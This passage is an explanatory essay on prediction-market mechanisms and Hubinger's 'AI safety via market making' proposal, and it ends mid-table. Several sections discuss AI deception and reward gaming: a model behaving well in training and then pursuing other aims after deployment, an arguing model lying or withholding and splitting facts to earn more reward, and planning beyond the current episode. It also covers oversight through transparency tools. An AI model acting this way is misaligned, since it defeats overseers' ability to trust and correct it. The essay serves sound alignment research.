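# Market-based designs for eliciting truth from AI systems

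## What makes the price in a prediction market informative?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated claim turns out true. Traders who back false claims lose money, so a contract's price can be read as the probability that the claim is true. Organisers have used these markets to forecast elections and company sales, and researchers have since applied the idea to AI systems. AI safety via market making trains a model to predict what a judge will believe after hearing every argument. Logical induction defines good beliefs as prices that no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in reasonable time can exploit for unlimited profit. In other experiments, AI agents bet against one another. Ordinary market prices carry information under fairly specific conditions, and whether the prices in these AI designs can be trusted depends on whether those conditions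 hold.

### Contracts and prices

In their survey *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) use the example of a contract that pays $1 if the authorities confirm avian flu in the United States before a given date, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 0.7 and is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average winnings, buys the contract below 70 cents and sells it above. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price moves towards a level at which nobody wants to trade. When the date arrives, someone declares whether the claim came true, which is called resolution, and the contracts pay out.

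The price in a prediction market is meant to reflect more information than any one trader has. For example, doctors, pharmacists and laboratory staff each see a small part of a flu season. If they all trade on what they see, the price comes to reflect all of it. Economists call this information aggregation.

Prediction markets have a good forecasting record, but their prices can miss much of what traders know. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange for election contracts, came closer to the result than major opinion polls 451 times out of 596. It also cites internal markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8, even though the official forecasters already knew the market prices. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reviews a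 study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, whose prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the traders' private information, which is what one would build a market to extract.

A price also doesn't show the evidence behind traders' bets. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) points out that traders keep this evidence to themselves, so anyone who acts on the price has to guess at it.

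### Paying one forecaster to be honest

A sponsor can pay one person for a forecast without a market, but the payment formula affects whether she reports what she believes. Suppose the sponsor pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes a claim at 0.8 and reports 0.8, she expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she instead reports certainty, she expects 0.8, so she gains by exaggerating. A proper scoring rule is a payment under which a forecaster expects the most by reporting what she believes. The relevant one here is the logarithmic rule, which pays a constant plus $b \log r$, where $r$ is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, $b$ sets the size of the stakes and log is the natural logarithm. Under this rule, a confident report earns a little more when it is right and loses a great deal when it is wrong, and for a risk-neutral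 forecaster the two effects balance exactly at her true belief.

Scoring rules work badly with crowds because they leave each forecaster with a separate answer, and Hanson notes that the literature on merging separate opinions into one probability is mostly discouraging. Markets merge opinions automatically, but they fail when there are few traders. If one person knows something about a question, and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it, nobody will bet against her, so the price won't reflect her knowledge.

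### The logarithmic market scoring rule

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) combines scoring rules with prediction markets. The market displays a probability that anyone may change at any time. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of their new report minus the score of the report it replaced, so traders gain by improving the forecast and lose by worsening it. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from $r_{old}$ to $r_{new}$ earns $b \log(r_{new}/r_{old})$, where the constant $b$ scales the payments.

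The same rule can run as a shop that sells contracts, which is how most software implements it. The shop is a market maker: a party, here a formula, that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Let $q_i$ be the number of contracts on outcome $i$ that traders hold. The market maker keeps a running total called the cost function,

$$C(q) = b \log \sum_i e^{q_i/b},$$

and charges each trader the difference between its value after the trade and its value before. The price of one more sliver of contract $i$ is the slope of this function,

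$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

Prices computed this way always lie between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1, so they behave as probabilities.

Take a yes/no question with $b = 100$ and no contracts sold. Both prices stand at 0.5 and the cost function stands at 100 log 2 = 69.3. A trader who believes "yes" at 0.8 starts buying "yes" contracts, and the price climbs as she buys. It reaches 0.8 after 138.6 contracts. The cost function then stands at 160.9, so she has paid 91.6, an average of 66 cents a contract. If the answer is yes she collects 138.6 and is 47.0 ahead. If it is no she loses the whole 91.6. At her own odds the trade is worth 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3. She would do worse to stop earlier or to push on:

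| Price at which she stops | Contracts bought | Cost, lost if "no" | Gain if "yes" | Expected profit at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 14.8 |

A later trader who thinks 0.8 is too high can sell until the price falls to 0.6. He earns 69.3 if the answer is no and loses 28.8 if it is yes. Together, he and the earlier trader gain 18.2 if the answer is yes and lose 22.3 if it is no, the same as a single trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.6. Because the intermediate prices cancel, the sponsor's total payment depends only on the opening price, the closing price and the outcome, however many people trade in between.

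The sponsor's loss is largest as the price of the right answer approaches 1. On a yes/no question that opens at 0.5, the loss is at most $b \log 2$, or 69.3 when $b$ is 100. (The market maker owes $q$ dollars on $q$ winning contracts and has taken in $C(q)$ less the initial 69.3. Since $C(q)$ always exceeds $q$, the loss never reaches 69.3.) With $m$ outcomes the limit is $b \log m$. In *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, Chen and Pennock treat this loss as the cost of gathering information, which is nearly literal in the logarithmic case. The trader's expected profit of 19.3 equals $b$ times the drop in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, between a forecast of 0.5 and one of 0.8.

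The sponsor has to choose $b$ in advance. A small $b$ keeps the subsidy small but lets a few purchases swing the price, while with a large $b$ even heavy trading barely moves it. Chen and Pennock call the choice more art than science.

The promise of honesty covers only a trader who trades once. Chen and Pennock describe the LMSR as truthful for a myopic trader, one who chooses each trade only for its immediate reward. A trader who can come back may do better by bluffing. She pushes the price the wrong way, waits for others to follow her, and then profits by correcting them. Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' private clues relate to one another. Chen and colleagues, whose results the survey reports, modelled an LMSR in which traders act in a fixed order. When the clues are independent of each other once the true answer is given, as with several noisy readings of one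 quantity, the only equilibrium (a state in which no trader can gain by changing her own behaviour alone) has every trader reveal what she knows at her first turn. When the clues are independent before the answer is known, as with separate pieces of a puzzle, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium brings all of the information into the price within a finite number of trades.

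### Wealth as a record of past accuracy

The LMSR pays for a forecast on one question. Over many questions, winners can influence later prices more because they have more money to bet.

Suppose Ada and Ben have 50 dollars each. Ada assigns a claim a probability of 0.9, and Ben assigns it 0.6. Each bets in proportion to belief, so Ada spends 45 dollars on "yes" contracts and 5 on "no" contracts, while Ben spends 30 and 20. Of the 100 dollars bet, 75 are on "yes", so the "yes" price at which payouts equal the money bet is 0.75. At that price, Ada gets 60 "yes" contracts and Ben gets 40. If the claim is true, Ada ends with 60 dollars and Ben with 40. If it is false, Ada ends with 20 and Ben with 80.

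Betting of this kind amounts to the Kelly criterion, a staking rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that in a market of Kelly bettors the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. When a question resolves, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave the actual outcome, divided by the market's price for it. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Ada's half of the money can be read as a prior probability of 0.5 that she is the one to trust. After the "yes", Bayes' rule raises her share to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6. If each trader gave a new question the same probability as before, the price would be 0.78 instead of 0.75.

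The market's total log loss therefore exceeds that of its best trader by at most $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the share of the money that this trader had at the start. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks, and does not grow with the number of questions. For Ada or Ben it is 0.69. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. The price closely followed the frequency with which the event had occurred, even though no trader ever learned anything, because money moved from inaccurate traders to accurate ones.

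The theorem compares the market only with its own traders. If they all make the same mistake, the price will be wrong too, and no wealth will shift to correct it. A trader's wealth also reflects her accuracy only on questions that have resolved, so she can grow rich on easy questions and then have a large influence on the price for hard ones she knows little about. These bettors also take the price as given, without considering what it reveals about other people's knowledge, and traders who do consider this behave very differently.

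### Why informed traders may refuse to trade

A trader with private information should wonder why anybody is willing to bet against her. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) shows that this reasoning can rule out trade altogether, and works through it step by step in a two-trader example.

Suppose Ada wins a dollar from Ben if a claim is true and pays him a dollar if it is false. A clue with five possible values is evidence about the claim, but neither trader sees its exact value. When the clue is 3, Ada knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3. Ada correctly calculates a 2/3 probability that the claim is true, Ben correctly calculates a 2/3 probability that it is false, and both are willing to bet.

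Ada and Ben can each also learn from the other's willingness to bet. If the clue were 1, Ben would know it exactly and refuse, because a 1 makes the claim probably true. So if Ada sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the clue must be 2, which favours Ben. Ada should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". Both then accept only when the clue is 3, which makes the claim exactly as likely to be true as false. The bet that looked good to both has an expected value of zero, so even a slightly risk-averse trader declines it.

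Milgrom and Stokey's general result, the no-trade theorem, is that private information, however good, gives nobody a reason to trade if three conditions hold. First, the traders have already shared out their risks as well as they can, so nobody trades for insurance. Second, they agree on how to interpret evidence. Third, when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable, meaning that each trader knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on.

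The theorem leaves open how information gets into prices if informed traders do not trade, a puzzle that Milgrom and Stokey raised themselves. In their model, prices can move, and even reveal everything, without any trade, because everyone works out what the new price must be. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that this assumes the answer. If every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price, the model does not need to explain how prices form. The objection seems right, and it matters to market designers because they have to supply the process that the model skips.

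Grossman and Stiglitz argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices cannot reflect all information when it costs money to acquire. If they did, traders who paid for information would earn nothing from it and would stop paying. Prices must therefore reflect only part of what informed traders know, so that those traders can earn a return on their information by trading on the rest.

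The money that rewards traders for finding information can come from two sources. One is uninformed traders, who bet for fun, from overconfidence, or to offset some other risk. They lose money on average, and their losses attract informed traders. The other is a sponsor, as with the LMSR, where traders as a group can expect to take money from the market maker, so even fully rational traders have reason to take part. Galanis gives this as one reason for using such a market maker in experiments, since the market can then work without uninformed traders. But the limit on the sponsor's loss also limits how much traders have reason to spend on research. With $b = 100$, traders on a yes/no question can together gain at most 69.3 from the sponsor, so nobody has reason to spend 100 on finding the answer unless they expect to win the rest from other traders.

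### Six features on which real markets rely

Human markets mostly get the following features from the world around them. The designer of an AI market has to build them in, and each missing feature weakens the case for trusting the market's prices.

1. Someone outside the market settles the outcome. Hanson's design assumes that people can check the answer afterwards with little controversy. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes how the two large exchanges manage it. At Kalshi an internal team checks each result against sources named in advance, and a committee takes the ambiguous cases. Polymarket relies on a system in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period; challenges arise in about 1.5% of cases and go to a vote. Hossain and colleagues add that the answer must arrive at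 a known date, which rules out questions that turn on judgement, such as whether a policy worked.

2. Traders stake wealth and can lose it. Hanson's market scoring rule makes each trader deposit enough to cover her worst result before her report counts. A trader who kept her winnings but escaped her losses would buy long shots at almost any price, and her bets would reveal nothing about her beliefs. Losses also do the sorting described above, since they shrink the influence of those who were wrong.

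3. Private information lies spread among the traders. If everyone has read the same newspaper, the price can at best summarise the newspaper. The spread can be very uneven. Bossaerts and colleagues, in a study of real LMSR markets that Galanis reviews, found that informed traders were a small minority, and that markets containing them forecast better than markets without them.

4. Rivals can enter freely. A wrong price is an offer of money to whoever can correct it, so the organiser does not need to know in advance who the experts are. Hanson stresses that traders choose their own topics and pay for misjudging their expertise. Correction can still be slow: when Rasooly and Rozzi, also in Galanis's review, randomly shifted the prices of 817 prediction markets, the effect was still there after 60 days.

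5. Errors are partly independent. The measure is error correlation, which records how far traders tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Averaging many forecasts cancels only the part of the error that they do not share. At a correlation of 0.6, even an endless supply of equally good forecasters removes at most 40% of the variance of a single one's error. Kota had three language models from different developers judge the outcomes of 1,189 Kalshi questions and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Combining the three raised accuracy from 82.4% for the best single model to 83.4%.

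6. Bets do not change the outcome. Chen and Pennock give the case of a software company that runs an internal market on its own delivery date. A developer who has bet on a delay can cause one. Shi, Conitzer and Guo, whose work the survey describes, designed payments that never reward a trader for harming the sponsor in this way, but in the worst case the sponsor's bill then grows with the number of traders.

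## How would market making train a model to give true answers?

Many questions that people want to ask an AI system depend on judgement, so nobody can declare the outcome that an ordinary prediction market needs. A trainer can ask people to rate the model's answers instead, but the ratings depend on what the raters know. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) compares the rater to a buyer who knows less than the seller. The price the buyer offers reflects her superficial preferences and may differ from the one she would offer if she knew everything.

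In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed using a judge's final opinion in place of the outcome. One model predicts that opinion, and another looks for arguments that change the prediction. The proposal grew out of AI safety via debate, an earlier scheme in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge.

### The training loop

The simplest version handles a yes/no question and has three participants: a model M that predicts, a model Adv that argues, and a human judge H.

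1. M reads the question and states $p_0$, the probability that H will answer "yes" at the end.
2. Adv reads the question, queries M as it likes, and writes an argument meant to move M's prediction as far as possible in either direction.
3. The argument joins the transcript. M reads the question again with the argument and states a new prediction, $p_1$.
4. Adv writes another argument, M predicts again, and so on until M's predictions stop changing or the run reaches a set number of rounds.
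5. H reads the question and all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p^*$.

Training then adjusts both models to lower their losses, which are numerical penalties for each step. M's loss for the prediction it made at step $t$ is the cross-entropy between that prediction and H's final answer,

$$L_{M,t} = -p^* \log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t),$$

and Adv's loss for the argument it then wrote is

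$$L_{Adv,t} = -\,|p_{t+1} - p_t|.$$

Adv therefore earns the absolute distance by which its argument moved M's prediction. The last argument in a run has no later prediction to score it, so trainers can use $p^*$ instead or run M once more. The extra run matters for training methods that trace how a small change in the argument would have changed the prediction, because they can trace this through M but not through a person.

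M's loss is again the logarithmic scoring rule, with H's opinion in place of the event, so M does best by predicting its expected value of $p^*$. If M assigns equal probability to H ending at 0.9 and at 0.1, its best prediction is 0.5. Its best prediction is also 0.5 if it assigns all its probability to H ending undecided, and a user cannot tell from the number alone which case applies.

After training, the developer deploys M and discards Adv. Hubinger expects Adv to end up being of little use, because M keeps learning from whatever Adv finds, which keeps changing Adv's target. A user asks M a question and takes its first prediction as the answer. Nobody has to write or read arguments at that stage, because M has learned to predict the conclusion they would lead to.

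### One run, worked through

Suppose the claim is that a lease allows the tenant to sublet. M starts at 0.5. Adv cites clause 4, which permits subletting, and M rises to 0.8. Adv then cites an amendment that requires the landlord's consent to sublet, and M drops to 0.3. H reads both arguments and ends at 0.3.

| M's prediction | Adv's reward for the argument that follows | M's loss | M's loss above the minimum |
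|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | – | 0.61 | 0 |

M's loss does not fall to zero even when its prediction is exactly right, because H is still unsure. When $p^*$ is 0.3, the lowest possible loss is 0.61, so training can reduce only the amount in the last column.

Adv earned 0.3 for citing clause 4, even though that argument moved M's prediction away from H's final belief, because Adv's reward does not depend on $p^*$. The correction has to come from training M, whose loss is largest on the prediction of 0.8. Over many runs on such leases, M learns that an amendment tends to follow clause 4, so its first prediction shifts to near 0.3 and stays there when Adv quotes the clause. Adv then earns nothing for quoting it and has to find an argument that M has not anticipated.

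If training succeeds completely, it reaches an equilibrium in which no argument available to Adv changes M's prediction, and that prediction matches H's final answer. Whether that answer is true depends on how H responds to good and bad arguments.

### Why a steady price should already contain the arguments

Hubinger came to the design by thinking about a trader who can influence the event she bets on. Suppose a contract trades at $p$, so that a "yes" share paying one dollar costs $p$ and a "no" share costs $1-p$. The trader has a budget $B$, too small to move the price. She can also take an action $a$ that changes the event's probability to $p_a$.

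If the action makes the event more likely, she first spends her budget on "yes" shares. She gets $B/p$ of them, each worth $p_a$ on average once she has acted, so she expects to end with $B\,p_a/p$. If the action makes the event less likely, she buys "no" shares and expects $B(1-p_a)/(1-p)$. Choosing the better side gives her

$$B \cdot \max\left(\frac{p_a}{p},\ \frac{1-p_a}{1-p}\right).$$

This equals $B$, a profit of zero, only when the action leaves the probability at $p$, and any other action makes money. So if such traders are watching a market and its price doesn't move, the price should already equal the probability of the event after all the actions they could take, including those nobody has taken.

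In market making, the event is H's final answer, the actions are arguments, and the price is M's prediction. A prediction that Adv cannot move should be close to what H would think after hearing all the arguments. Ordinary prediction markets depend on traders being unable to change the outcome, but here the price reflects the arguments because Adv can use them to change H's answer. But the formula does not distinguish arguments that inform H from those that mislead or frighten H, since both change the final answer.

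Hubinger notes that the analogy has a gap because a real run has a limited number of steps. He argues that if the run continues until M settles, no single further argument should move M by much, because Adv would already have used any argument that could.

Adv's actual reward also differs from the trader's payoff. Hubinger describes the payoff as looking much like a distance with a different slope on each side, and the slopes can differ greatly. Each point of upward movement earns the trader $1/p$ per dollar of budget, and each point of downward movement earns $1/(1-p)$, whereas Adv's reward per point is the same in both directions.

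| Move | Adv's reward | Trader's expected profit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 to 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

At a price of 0.1, Adv gains equally from doubling the price or bringing it to zero, while the trader would earn nine times as much by doubling it. At 0.3, the trader would choose an argument that raises the price to 0.5, while Adv would choose one that lowers it to 0.05.

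The two payoffs are both zero in a perfect equilibrium, where no argument moves M, but they differ when training stops short of that, as any real training run will. If M puts a claim at 0.01 and a good argument would raise it to 0.02, a trader could double her money, but Adv would earn only 0.01, hardly enough to reward the search for that argument. So there will probably be less pressure to correct M's predictions about unlikely claims than to correct prices in the market that inspired the design.

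Adv also cannot lose. It otherwise resembles a trader who buys, makes her argument and immediately sells at M's next price. If M overreacts to a weak argument, Adv keeps the reward no matter how H later answers.

### Buying truth from a liar

While working on the proposal, Hubinger found that it closely resembled an earlier scheme by Katja Grace called "How to buy a truth from a liar". In Grace's scheme, a buyer wants information from a seller who may lie, and she rewards him whenever what he tells her changes her mind. The seller therefore gains only from telling her things that she finds convincing, whatever conclusion they support.

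Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, examined market making and judged it untenable. A dishonest Adv that plans ahead would split its information into ever smaller pieces to collect more reward, so Adv has to be myopic. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage, for reasons he gives in his comparison with debate.

A seller paid in this way also has a reason to hold back context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. The seller has a striking clue that would raise her estimate to 0.4, and a second fact that would bring it down to 0.2 if she also heard it. If his payment is the change in her estimate, he gets 0.3 for the clue alone and 0.1 for both, so he keeps the second fact to himself. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see this as a failure of fact-checking, because the payment rewards a persuasive claim and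 discourages the correction that should come with it.

Market making deals with this by allowing another turn and by changing whose belief counts. After the clue moves M's prediction to 0.4, Adv can earn 0.2 by supplying the missing fact. M's loss then compares its earlier prediction of 0.4 with a final answer of 0.2. Grace's buyer pays according to her current belief, whereas M predicts what H will believe at the end. So once M has learned the second fact, the clue alone should no longer move its prediction to 0.4.

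### Answers longer than "yes" or "no"

A model that gives only probabilities is of limited use, particularly since it will get some of them wrong and doesn't explain them. Hubinger therefore extends the scheme to arbitrary questions. M now gives a probability distribution over all the texts H might write as a final answer, a kind of output language models already produce. M's loss depends on how much probability it gave to the answer H wrote. Adv's reward depends on how badly M's distribution before an argument predicts M's distribution after it. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes Adv as trying to make M "change its mind".

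Suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed. M gives 60% to answers that blame corrosion, 30% to answers that blame overloading, and the rest to others. Adv produces the weight records of the lorries that crossed that day, and M moves to 20% for corrosion and 70% for overloading. If H finally blames overloading, M's loss is 1.20 for the first distribution and 0.36 for the second, treating all answers that blame overloading as one. The deployed M would sample its answers from its distribution, so a user would get the kind of explanation H would have reached.

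Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise market making further, to any decision, and change how the arguments earn their reward. Copies of one model take turns, each contributing one piece of information, until a copy estimates that nothing it could add would earn a positive reward. After each contribution, the evaluator records what she would choose if she had to decide then. When the process ends, she uses all the information to value each of those choices. Each copy's reward is the value of her choice after its contribution minus the value of her choice before it, minus the price of the information.

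Suppose the predictions in the lease example, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, are the evaluator's successive choices, scored by the logarithmic rule against her final belief of 0.3. Citing clause 4 earns −0.50 and citing the amendment earns 0.58, where Adv would have received 0.3 and 0.5. The two rewards add up to 0.08, the same as for a single argument that moved her straight from 0.5 to 0.3. The intermediate scores cancel, as they do in the LMSR, so the misleading argument directly lowers its author's reward. Under Hubinger's rule, that argument stops earning a reward only once M has learned not to be misled by it.

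Payment at the end requires the evaluator to record a choice after every contribution, whereas H answers only once. The copies' incentives are also imperfect. In the equilibrium that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh derive, the first copy offers information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. That information may not be the most useful, because a sound claim may be easy to attack and hard to defend.

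### Questioning earlier copies of Adv

Adv could lie, and H might have no way to find out. Hubinger borrows a remedy he had earlier described for debate. Each argument comes with a frozen copy of Adv, saved when it wrote the argument. At later steps, Adv can question that copy and use transparency tools to work out what it is doing from its internal computations.

Suppose M's prediction is 0.3 and Adv invents a court ruling that raises it to 0.7. At the next step, Adv questions the copy that cited the ruling, finds that its account of the case contradicts itself, and shows this in a new argument. M's prediction falls back to 0.3, and Adv earns 0.4 for exposing the lie. If this happens regularly, M learns that lies get caught and do not affect H's final answer, so its prediction stops changing in response to them and Adv earns nothing by lying.

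This depends on Adv being able to catch its earlier copies lying. Hubinger claims only that the method discourages lies that would be caught, and hopes that this covers all lies. A lie that questioning doesn't expose would still change M's prediction, and then H's belief.

### Overseeing M

Cross-examination does nothing to keep M honest, and M is the model that people will use. M might become deceptive, behaving well in training so that its developers deploy it and then pursuing some other aim. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to M's prediction loss, based on H's verdict after examining M with M's own help. Adv's loss gets a similar term, again with M helping H.

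H checks in particular whether each model is still myopic. For Adv, that means looking for signs that it plans over several steps. The danger with M is subtler because its predictions can influence the outcome they predict. Adv reads them and chooses its arguments accordingly, and H reads those arguments. If M optimized for its later losses, it could make predictions that steer the run towards an answer that is easy to forecast. Hubinger wants M to act as a counterfactual oracle, a predictor that answers as though its prediction would have no effect.

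Letting M help to judge M is circular. The plan is for M and the oversight to improve together. As M gets better at forecasting H's considered opinion, it becomes a better adviser on questions about models, provided that its training includes plenty of such questions. H should then notice planning when it first appears and penalise it before it grows into deception. The scheme needs to work from early in training, because M's advice would be of little use if M had already become deceptive. Hubinger offers this as a hope and does not specify a test that H could use to recognise myopia.

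### Why Hubinger prefers it to debate

*Large Language Model Alignment* classes market making as a variant of debate, and Hubinger expects the two to reach similar results. He claims they differ little on yes/no questions. On open-ended questions, two debaters put forward the two most convincing positions, whereas Adv can raise any position that would sway H. He concludes that market making should come closer to what H would believe on full reflection. It has this advantage only if the run is long enough for Adv to raise those other positions and H can keep them all in mind.

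Hubinger gives most weight to an argument about myopia. A debater is rewarded at the end of a debate, so it has to plan several moves ahead, and its developers must make sure that it doesn't plan beyond that debate. A debater that also cared about future debates might behave well in training in order to act differently after deployment. Detecting this means finding out how far ahead a model is planning, which Hubinger thinks is very hard. Adv is rewarded at every step, so it has no need to plan beyond its next argument. An overseer would only have to detect whether it plans multiple steps ahead at all, which he considers much easier. He did not test this judgement about what transparency tools will be able to do.

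M can also serve as an overseer separate from the model that argues, whereas in basic debate the debaters have to oversee each other. Hubinger discounts this benefit because an overseer could be added to debate as well. He weighs it against the drawback of having to train two models safely, M and Adv. He also concedes that market making shares debate's most serious weakness, which is that the equilibrium will be false if false arguments convince H more than true ones.

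### What people have built

The proposal describes how to train models, but the implementations omit the training. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that open-weight language models could play the roles, but had not yet built the steps that update the models based on their losses. M did not learn from its errors, so it was not trained to predict Adv's replies.

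*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran complete market-making cycles on benchmark questions, using prompts alone. The same language model played both parts in each run. As M, it gave a claim with its reasoning and a probability. As the trader, it wrote an argument to shift that probability as far as it could. No judge gave a final answer, and the experimenters compared M's first and last judgements with the benchmark's correct answers. M was therefore estimating whether its own claim was right, whereas Hubinger's M predicts someone else's opinion. The experiment measures whether a model improves its answers when challenged, which is one part of the proposal.

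Their rule for deciding that M has settled is also loose. A run ends after ten judgements, or earlier if M's last three predictions lie within 0.2 of one another. Predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 meet this condition, even though M's prediction is still rising by 0.1 a round and has crossed from "no" to "yes". Hubinger's argument about steady prices does not apply to a run that stops there, because the trader may well have another argument that would move M.

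## Does market making settle on the true answer?

The case for market making depends on three conditions. Training must bring M to a point where no argument changes its prediction. That prediction must match what H would conclude after hearing every argument, and H's conclusion must be true. After Hubinger published the proposal, other alignment researchers described ways each condition could fail, and he replied to most of them. Two later experiments used language models in the roles but did not train them.

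### Profit from timing

Adv earns the distance by which each argument moves M, so its income depends on the order in which it presents its facts. Suppose it holds two facts of equal strength that point in opposite directions. If it cites both at once, M stays at 0.5 and Adv earns nothing. If it cites the favourable fact alone, M rises to 0.88, and when it adds the unfavourable one, M falls back to 0.5. Adv has earned 0.38 twice, or 0.76 in all, and M is back where it started. (The figure of 0.88 assumes that each fact multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by 7.4.)

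The gain grows with the number of facts. Suppose Adv holds ten facts of this strength on each side. If it puts all ten favourable facts into one argument, M goes almost to 1. The ten unfavourable facts then bring M back to 0.5, and Adv earns 1.0 in two moves. If it alternates instead, one fact for and one against, it makes twenty moves of 0.38 and earns 7.6. If it can also split every fact into two weaker halves, it makes forty moves of 0.23 and earns 9.2. Finer splitting brings the total close to 10. This only works if Adv has facts on both sides. When all its facts favour the same side, splitting them moves M the same total distance in more steps.

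Katja Grace's scheme of paying an expert for each change of mind has the same weakness. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, the buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the expert chooses which pieces to show, and the payments stop after a fixed period. Grace argues that the expert's most profitable plan must leave the buyer with the correct conclusion, because otherwise he could earn one more payment by showing the rest of the evidence. That argument doesn't limit how many payments he collects along the way, and it holds only if he has time to show the rest. Suppose an expert has ten facts on each side and alternates between them one at a time, but gets only nine turns. If he starts and ends with a fact that supports the claim, the buyer finishes with a probability of 0.88, although the full evidence supports 0.5.

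Paul Christiano judged Grace's scheme untenable because an expert could split his information in this way, but he was not judging market making itself. Hubinger requires Adv to be myopic, so it gains nothing by splitting information this way. It puts every fact that pushes M in one direction into a single argument, because that immediately moves M furthest, and puts the opposing facts into the next argument.

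Hubinger also argues that other approaches need myopia too. Imitative amplification, which trains a model to copy a person who can consult the model, would go wrong if the model learned to make that person easier to predict. He wants agents trained on rewards, like debaters, to plan no further than the present episode, and concludes that almost any approach will need some form of myopia. If he is right, the need for myopia is a drawback that rival schemes share, but that is no reason to expect training to produce it.

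Myopia also doesn't remove the profit in the example with two facts. An Adv that looks only one step ahead would cite the favourable fact for 0.38 and then, finding nothing better to do, the unfavourable one for another 0.38. That income ends only when M has learned that the unfavourable fact follows the favourable one and stays at 0.5 throughout. (Rewards computed in hindsight would also remove the profit, since the move to 0.88 would score badly against a final belief of 0.5.)

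### A truthful M leaves Adv with nothing to earn

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that training would settle at this point. If M gives the right answer immediately and keeps to it, Adv earns zero at every step. Adv does better if it randomizes its arguments, because M then can't predict which arguments H will see and so can't predict H's final answer with certainty.

He illustrated this with a counting problem. Someone flips a large number of coins, and the question is how many came up heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but H sees only the coins that Adv reveals, one at a time. H reports the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins, which is the right estimate if Adv picks coins at random.

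Suppose 530 of 1,000 coins are heads and the game runs for ten rounds. H will finish by counting the 990 unseen coins as 495 heads and adding about five heads from the ten coins Adv revealed. M is predicting H's answer, so it opens near 500 even though it can see that the true number is 530. M can't know which coins Adv will pick, and each revealed head raises its prediction by about half a coin, while each revealed tail lowers it by about as much. Adv therefore earns roughly 0.5 in every round, however well M learns to predict H. Shah noted that H could adopt a cleverer rule to solve this problem, but thought it unreasonable to expect H to find such a rule for every question.

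In this example H could never have reached the truth in ten rounds. If the run were long enough to show every coin and Adv showed them all, H would end on the true number, M would predict it from the start, and Adv would earn nothing. Shah argued that Adv would therefore do better to reveal a coin in some rounds and nothing in others. M would then have to allow for coins that H might never see, and its prediction would shift with each new round.

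Hubinger replied that such an Adv is not myopic in his sense. His myopic Adv treats M as fixed and chooses the argument that earns the most in the current step. Shah's Adv chooses its way of arguing partly for the effect it has had on M's training, which Hubinger counts as planning. He compares this to the distinction in decision theory between agents that consider only what their act will cause and agents that also consider what their way of acting implies about how others have already responded to it.

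To see how far this reply goes, suppose there are ten coins, seven of them heads, and ten rounds, just enough to show every coin. The table gives Adv's reward in the first round, assuming M expects Adv to keep the same habit in every later round.

| How often M expects Adv to show a coin | M's opening prediction | Adv's reward for showing a coin | Adv's reward for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 7.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
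| Half of the rounds | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Five rounds in seven | 6.4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

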